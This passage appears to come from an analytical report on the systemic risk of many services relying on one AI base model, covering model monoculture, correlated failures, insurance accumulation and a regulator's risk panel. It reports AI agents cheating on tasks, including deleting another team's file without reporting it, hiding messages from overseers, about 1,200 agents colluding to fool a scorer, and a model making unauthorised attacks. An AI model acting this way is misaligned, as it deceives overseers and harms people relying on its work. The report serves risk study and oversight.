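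The safety lead also ran on the same model, so a check can be useful without a different model. But the model's values were not the main problem in this study, since single agents behaved much better than teams. If M itself tends to send patients home in doubtful cases, a second copy of M in charge probably won't help. The researchers did not test reviewers on a different model, so the reviewers' poor results are not evidence that mixing models would have worked better.

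### Similar wording and similar values

If models' answers are becoming more alike, their values might be too, but most of the research measures only the answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' reviews of 742 books with reviews by people. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), people's average rating of a book could fall anywhere, while the averages for Llama 2's chat model were mostly above 0.85. The models' code also used a narrower range of methods than people's, but it was more often correct and efficient, so less variety was partly an improvement.

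Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extended the question to more than 70 models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scoring how similar the answers were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

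In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of their similarity. Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

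None of this shows that the models share values. Two models can agree or disagree about which patients should go home, regardless of how similar their letters are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These were models from 2024, but the differences are too large to treat all models as having one set of values.

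Measuring models' values requires counting their decisions. A hospital could give two models 100 borderline cases, limit the answers to "send home" or "keep in", and repeat each case in several wordings. If doctors are divided on those cases but both models answer "send home" for the same 90 patients, the models share a narrow value, even if the letters they write vary widely.

### Harms that need one bad system and harms that need many

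Suppose each base model has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, and ten systems can either share one model or run on ten independent ones. On average, a tenth of one system is flawed in both cases, but the risk is distributed differently:

| Flawed systems needed for the harm | Chance with one shared model | Chance with ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% |
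| At least two | 1% | 0.43% |
| At least three | 1% | 0.011% |
| All ten | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Diversity among models makes a harm more likely if one flawed system can cause it, and less likely if it takes two or more. One system is enough to leak patients' records or to help someone make a biological weapon. Someone seeking a weapon can also try all ten models and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Harms that need many systems include closing every discharge service in a country, or shifting medical practice everywhere before anyone notices.

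Diversity helps most in monitoring. The chance that an agent and its monitor both have the flaw is 1% if they share a model and 0.01% if their models are independent.

Real models are only partly independent. If about half of each model's 1% risk came from a cause common to all ten, the chance that at least one had the flaw would be 5.4%, and the chance that all ten did would be about 0.5%. Diversity would then halve the risk of every model having the flaw, instead of nearly eliminating it.

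The alternatives may also be worse. If the best model has a 1% chance of the flaw and the other nine have a 3% chance each, using all ten raises the chance of at least one bad system to about 25%. A rule requiring every hospital to use a different model could therefore increase the danger from a single bad system.

Model diversity also fails if agents react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents on entirely different models can still face a common risk that adding more agents won't remove. This happens when the agents follow their peers and the strength of that tendency changes with conditions. For example, trading agents on ten different models could all start selling because they saw the others sell.

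### Repairing one model for everyone

Researchers can concentrate their work on a shared model, and a repair can reach every customer of a hosted model at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that a group of agents is easier to maintain and more predictable when they all use one model, but that making the agents different takes resources.

Some evidence suggests that repairs can have broad effects. Askin and colleagues made models misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad answers to one kind of task, such as financial advice. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers to a single kind of task. In most cases misbehaviour fell almost to zero, even when the good answers were for a different kind of task from the bad ones. But the models were fairly small and their misalignment was recent, and a disposition from pretraining could be harder to remove.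 A rate near zero on a few hundred test questions also can't rule out a flaw that appears once in a million requests.

An update can just as easily spread a fault. Nagaraj and Lee list a bad update among the shocks that would hit every agent on a model at once, and Hammond and colleagues recommend releasing updates gradually. Suppose M's provider first gives an update to five hospitals for a week, and each writes 100 letters a day. If the update spoils one letter in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 3,500 letters will show the fault is 97%. If it spoils one in 100,000, the chance is about 3%. Gradual release can therefore catch common faults only if someone checks the letters, and even then it will probably miss rare ones.

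### Separate agents on the same model

Using one agent for everyone is different from using one base model for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios where users competed for something scarce, such as appointments or a computing budget. In each comparison, the single agent and the team ran on the same model.

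In one set of scenarios, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. To succeed, an agent had to book the patient before a deadline and find a new time for whoever lost their slot. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent succeeded in 92.6% of cases, while a team whose agents could message one another succeeded in 56.9%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 84.6% and 70.2%. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 team missed, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, so missing information was usually not the reason.

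When agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything also fell, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Better instructions helped in the clinic, where three extra rules, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3%.

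These results show that agents with the same weights don't automatically cooperate. Every team shared a model, so the results are not evidence for or against using different models. They also don't settle whether one agent should serve everyone, because the scores don't measure the risk that one manipulated agent could mishandle every patient's booking.

### What is still conjecture about copies acting together

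Identical agents can act alike without any contact. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents received identical prompts and chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. They had to split between the services to finish the most jobs. When all nine chose the same service, they finished fewer jobs than they could have expected by choosing at random with the best odds. The agents had not agreed on anything, and none was misbehaving.

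Hammond and colleagues treat this kind of sameness as a risk for whole networks of agents. If many agents run on a few similar models, they may share biases, security flaws and ways of failing, and the network can cause harm even if each agent passes its own tests. They recommend using more varied models, watching for agents that behave alike, and giving extra protection to the models that most others depend on. They support their argument more with reasoning than with measurements of deployed agents.

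To coordinate misbehaviour, agents would have to work towards a common end, not just act alike. Hammond and colleagues say that most research on collusion between AI systems is speculative or covers simple settings. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text undetected 26% of the time, and models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Copies of one model share a lot of knowledge, but an overseer running on the same model would have that knowledge too, so a different model could be a worse monitor in this respect.

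Agents on the same team have already misbehaved together. Paliskara and colleagues cite two 2026 incidents, one involving Hugging Face and one in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. They point out that this kind of misalignment arose even though the agents shared a goal of solving a security task. It is still conjecture that copies in separate organisations, with no common task, would recognise one another and work together against the people overseeing them. Neither Hammond and colleagues nor the 2026 agent studies report an example.

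Researchers could test part of this conjecture by placing copies of M in several simulated hospitals and giving each a chance to hide another's mistake. They would then repeat the test with a mixture of M and other models. If copies of M hid mistakes for one another more often than for agents running other models, that would be evidence that sharing a model makes collusion more likely.

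## Turning the measurements into a risk signal

Suppose a health ministry has mapped what depends on the base model M, run switching drills and compared M's errors with those of N, the usual fallback. Merging these results, which are in different units, into one score for ranking models would hide what the ministry needs to know to choose a response. For example, the ministry couldn't tell from the score whether the problem is a dangerous disposition, which a switching drill won't fix, or the lack of an adequate fallback, which more safety tests won't provide.

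A panel keeps the results apart and gives each one a range. These figures are invented:

| Measurement | M's result | Range | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, weighted by criticality | 45% | 38% to 61% | Some vendors don't name their model |
| Critical services still down a day after losing M | 30% | 18% to 45% | Only 40 services have run a drill |
| Correlation between M's errors and N's | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | The test had 1,000 cases |
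| Hazard: runs with an unauthorised action | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.9% | Only three such runs in 1,000 |
| Change in reach over a year | +15 points | −2 to +36 points | Both years' maps are uncertain |

The last range is wide because last year's reach, estimated at 30%, could have been from 25% to 40%. M's reach may not have risen. The ministry could narrow the range by comparing only the services it traced in both years.

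Hazard should have a separate row for each kind of failure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in ordinary content but cheated on tasks more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A hospital whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably care more about hidden instructions than about cheating.

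These rows also go out of date when the model changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and simulated every action, so customers would not see the same rate. The result still shows that a newer version can be worse on a particular hazard, so the ministry can't apply M's old figure to an update.

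### Why centrality alone misranks models

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and filed no report. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

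The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Grok 4.7, which was second from the bottom, cheated in 50.9%. Suppose that 60% of a country's services ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% on Grok 4.7. (Both shares are invented.) A simple measure of how much cheating to expect is

expected exposure = reach × rate of misbehaviour

The exposure is 0.48% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.09% for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 would therefore produce more than ten times as much cheating, but a ranking by reach would put GPT-6.2 Astra above it, because GPT-6.2 Astra has six times the reach. The calculation assumes that every service does the same amount of work and that the models cheat as often in real use as in the tests.

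Small errors in the rates wouldn't change the order. GPT-6.2 Astra would have to cheat in about 8.5% of runs before its exposure matched Grok 4.7's. Comparisons between the better models are much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%. With a reach of 60%, its exposure could be from 0.7% to 4.7%.

Those intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. Tests may miss cheating, so the AI Security Institute treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. Real work also differs from test scenarios, and cheating on a report does less harm than cheating on a prescription check.

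Expected exposure is still a single number, and it can leave out as much as reach does. A model with a reach of 1% that cheated in 48% of runs would have the same exposure as GPT-6.2 Astra in the example, 0.48%. The first model needs repair or replacement, while GPT-6.2 Astra would need a plan for a failure in all its dependents at once.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Expected loss is the average loss over all outcomes, weighted by probability. Worst-case loss covers only the bad outcomes. A common measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst day in every 1,000.

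Suppose the country has 1,000 services, and each does one task a day. The model with 60% reach runs 600 of them and the model with 10% runs 100. Each model cheats at its measured rate, independently from one task to the next. On one day in 1,000, a common fault also spoils every task that a model does:

| | 60% reach, 0.8% cheating | 10% reach, 50.9% cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled tasks on an average day, without the common fault | 4.8 | 50.9 |
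| Average with the common fault included | 5.4 | 50.9 |
| Spoiled tasks on the day of a common fault | 600 | 100 |

The common fault hardly changes either average, so the second model looks riskier on expected loss, even though the first looks riskier on the worst day in 1,000. Over the worst 1% of days, the average is close to 70 spoiled tasks for both models. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the share of cases it covers.

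The one-in-1,000 chance is the weakest part of this calculation. The example assumes it is the same for both models, and the cheating rates don't help to estimate it. A model that cheats often might also be more likely to have a serious common fault, but the tracker doesn't measure that.

### How insurers add up linked losses

Insurers call the same problem accumulation, meaning the total claims that one event could cause. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause linked losses across industries and countries. Natural catastrophes have clearer limits in space and time. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by not covering too many houses on one coast, but M's customers may be anywhere.

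Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for up to $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If 600 of the firms rely on M, one fault in M could cost the insurer up to $600 million. Its customers might still look varied because they include, say, a bakery chain, a law practice and a hospital. Asia Insurance Review quotes a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla about hidden correlation in "seemingly diverse portfolios".

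The insurer can find the accumulation by asking each applicant which base models it relies on, including those inside products it buys, and adding up the cover for each model. The $600 million is a maximum, since some firms would catch the fault or have little work affected. Tests of the firms' products could justify a lower figure. Without them, the insurer should assume it might have to pay the full amount.

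The report by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The zones could help an insurer decide which policies to examine first, but Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) points out that they don't include failure probabilities. They therefore don't help with the hazard row.

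The insurance market might provide a warning. Cueto writes that the report lists rising premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and tougher documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. Premiums also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a year of expensive storms, so exclusions that specifically mention AI would be better evidence. Cueto cites a Reuters report that in August 2026 insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

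### Fixed cutoffs, rankings and sudden changes

To use the panel as a warning system, someone has to decide which results call for action. The easiest rule to explain is a fixed cutoff. For example, the ministry might act on any model whose weighted reach exceeds 50%. M's estimate of 45% is below that cutoff, but its range of 38% to 61% extends above it. The ministry could reasonably start cheap responses, such as extra tests, when the upper end of the range passes the cutoff, and wait until the lower end passes it before starting expensive ones, such as making hospitals change supplier.

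Rankings suit a ministry with limited staff. If it can examine three models a year, it can choose the top three. But a ranking always puts some model first, even in a year when none is important enough to worry about, and the fourth model may be almost as important as the third. A ranking therefore shouldn't trigger legal duties by itself.

An alarm for sudden changes can detect rapid adoption of a model before it passes the cutoff. It should track percentage points rather than growth rates, because a model that goes from 40% to 50% gains ten times as many services as one that doubles from 1% to 2%. The alarm can miss slow growth, though. If it goes off only when reach rises by 5 points in a quarter, a model that gains 2 points every quarter can gain 40 points in five years without setting it off. A fixed cutoff would catch that model, so the two rules work best together.

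### Who could do what

Different people can act on each row of the panel.

| Signal | Response | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| High reach and an update due | More testing before release, then a staged rollout | Developer |
| A hazard has risen since the last version | Delay the update, or keep the old version available | Developer |
| Critical services with slow or untested fallbacks | Switching drills | Customers |
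| High error correlation between M and the fallback | A less similar fallback, or checks by people | Customers |
| Too much cover resting on one model | A cap on new policies, or reinsurance | Insurer |
| Reach near or above the cutoff | Duties to report incidents, major customers and coming changes | Regulator |

Customers can start without waiting for a regulator or a complete map. Cueto reports that Zurich recommends limiting what AI systems may do and testing whether an organisation can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives and keep critical activities running. Developers and insurers can each act on their own records, but only a regulator can require all of them to share that information.

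Most of these responses leave the same number of services relying on M, but make a failure less likely or recovery faster. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the worst-case loss from a shared model, and that regulators need to limit shared dependence before problems occur. Their proof for irreversible harm assumes that no reviewer can stop the harmful action before it takes effect. That assumption may hold for an instant payment that the bank can't recall, but not for a discharge letter that a doctor reads before sending.

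Another remedy their model allows is to remove the agent's ability to take the irreversible action. If the discharge agent has no access to prescriptions, a fault in M can't make it cancel them. This is usually a much smaller change than moving half the country's hospitals to other models, and it avoids the risk that one of those models is worse than M.

### Checking the signal against real outages

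The dependency map makes predictions that the ministry can check. Before any outage, it should save a dated list of the services it expects to stop if M does, and the ones it expects to keep running. After an outage, somebody who hasn't seen the list should ask the hospitals what happened. Suppose the ministry's list covers 200 services:

| Prediction | Stopped | Kept running |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop | 48 | 12 |
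| Would keep running | 15 | 125 |

The ministry expected 60 services to stop, and 48 of them (80%) did. Another 15 stopped that were not on its list, so the list included 76% of the 63 services that stopped. The 12 that kept running may have had a fallback that the map left out, or may have moved to another model since the last check. The 15 missed services are more worrying, because each probably relies on M through a supplier that the map doesn't show. The ministry should trace all 15 and check whether other services use the same suppliers.

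A service that nobody used on the night of the outage will seem to have kept running, so the ministry should count only services that had work to do. It should also compare its results with those from a simple list of the five most popular vendors' products. If the list would have done as well, the map wasn't worth making for this purpose.

Outages happen often enough to test the map in this way, but serious common faults don't. If the ministry sees none in ten years, the chance of one could still be as high as 26% a year, so that record can't show whether the panel's hazard figures are right. Deliberately putting errors into test copies of the services can show how far a fault would spread, but not how often such faults occur.

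Tests for rare events also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 updates contain a serious fault, and a warning test flags 16 of those 20 but also flags 10% of the sound updates. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, about one in seven, will be real.

An unreliable signal can be good enough to trigger more tests but not to trigger a withdrawal. If a serious fault costs $10 million and extra testing catches half of such faults, testing after each alarm prevents about $700,000 in losses on average, so it is worthwhile if the tests cost $200,000. Withdrawing M for a month would prevent at most $1.4 million in losses per alarm, so it would not be worthwhile if it cost $5 million.

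### How people can game the measurements

Once a cutoff brings extra duties, companies have a reason to stay below it. M's provider could sell the same weights as M Health, M Legal, M Office and M Code. If M had a reach of 60%, each name might have 15%, below a cutoff of 20%, but a fault in the weights would still affect all 60%. The ministry should apply the cutoff to all versions that share the same weights or descend from them, taken together, even though the provider may have honest reasons for using several names. If the provider won't say which versions these are, a test for identical wrong answers can help find them.

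Customers can improve their scores by signing a contract with a second supplier they never use, so the substitutability row should count only fallbacks that have passed a drill.

Developers can train a model to do well on the hazard tests without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which helps, but a developer could still train on similar tasks. Agents can also undermine a test. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. People therefore need to do some checks on a hazard figure, especially when it is surprisingly good.

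### Does a central model attract more attacks?

So far, the calculations have treated reach and hazard as separate. Nagaraj and Lee argue that they are linked when the danger is a deliberate attack. In their model, the worst-case loss rises with the number of agents on a shared model if the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number and the cost of the attack doesn't grow. A simplified version of the attacker's calculation is

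expected gain = chance of success × gain per dependent × number of dependents − cost of attack

Suppose an attack costs $500,000, succeeds one time in 100, and brings in $1,000 per dependent when it succeeds. On average, the attacker profits only if the model has more than 50,000 dependents. With 100,000 dependents, the average profit is $500,000.

Both conditions are plausible for some attackers and wrong for others. An attacker who wants to cause as much disruption as possible, or to sell access to as many victims as possible, gains more from a larger target, but one who wants a single bank's records doesn't. The attacker who took over the npm package event-stream passed over more than a thousand packages that had at least as much reach.

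The attack's cost may also grow, since a provider with more customers can spend more on security. If each additional dependent adds $10 to the cost in the example, the attacker loses $500,000 on average, however many dependents the model has. Some dependents may have checks that stop the attack, so success against M doesn't mean success against all of them.

A researcher could find out which case is closer to reality by comparing the number of serious attacks each provider faces with the number of dependents it has. The comparison would have to allow for large providers probably detecting more of the attacks against them. Until someone does this, the ministry should treat reach as a reason to test M's security more often, but should not raise M's hazard figure by a fixed amount.

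Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that when trouble can spread from one organisation to others, each spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm to the rest. This doesn't depend on how attackers choose a target. If a safeguard costs a hospital $100,000 and saves it $60,000, the hospital won't buy it, even if it would save other hospitals another $90,000. In their model, the shortfall grows with the organisation's reach, which is a good argument for requiring or subsidising safeguards at the most central vendors.

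An attacker could also use the ministry's map. Publishing that most hospitals rely on M would help an attacker little, because anyone can guess which models are popular. Publishing that 80 emergency departments depend on a small gateway with two maintainers and no tested fallback would be more dangerous. The ministry could publish each model's range for a whole sector and give the detailed map only to the organisations on it and their regulators, but then outside researchers couldn't find the map's mistakes.

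A public warning can do harm too. If hospitals all respond to an alarm about M by moving to N, they may overload N, and a year later N could be the model with a reach of 60%. When the ministry publishes an alarm, it should therefore say what it wants hospitals to do, such as run a drill or delay an update.

### The objection that centrality measures popularity

Critics could object that a central model is simply a popular one, and that it is popular because it is good. Gray Swan's results give this some support. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that lead Ramp's index of business payments. A rule that discouraged using central models could push hospitals towards models that behave worse.

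This is a strong objection to treating reach as evidence of hazard, but a much weaker one to using reach to estimate how many services a fault would affect. That number is the same whether people chose the model for its quality or its price. A good model can also leave its users less prepared for a fault, if years without trouble lead them to stop testing their fallbacks.

Popularity and centrality also differ in practice. A rarely used model, like the hospital's payment approver, may do more critical work than a heavily used one, like its email sorter. Market share would not capture that difference, but a panel that includes criticality and fallbacks can.

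Outage records can show how often this matters for real models. If market share is as good as the panel at predicting which outages do serious harm, regulators should use market share, because it is far cheaper to collect.
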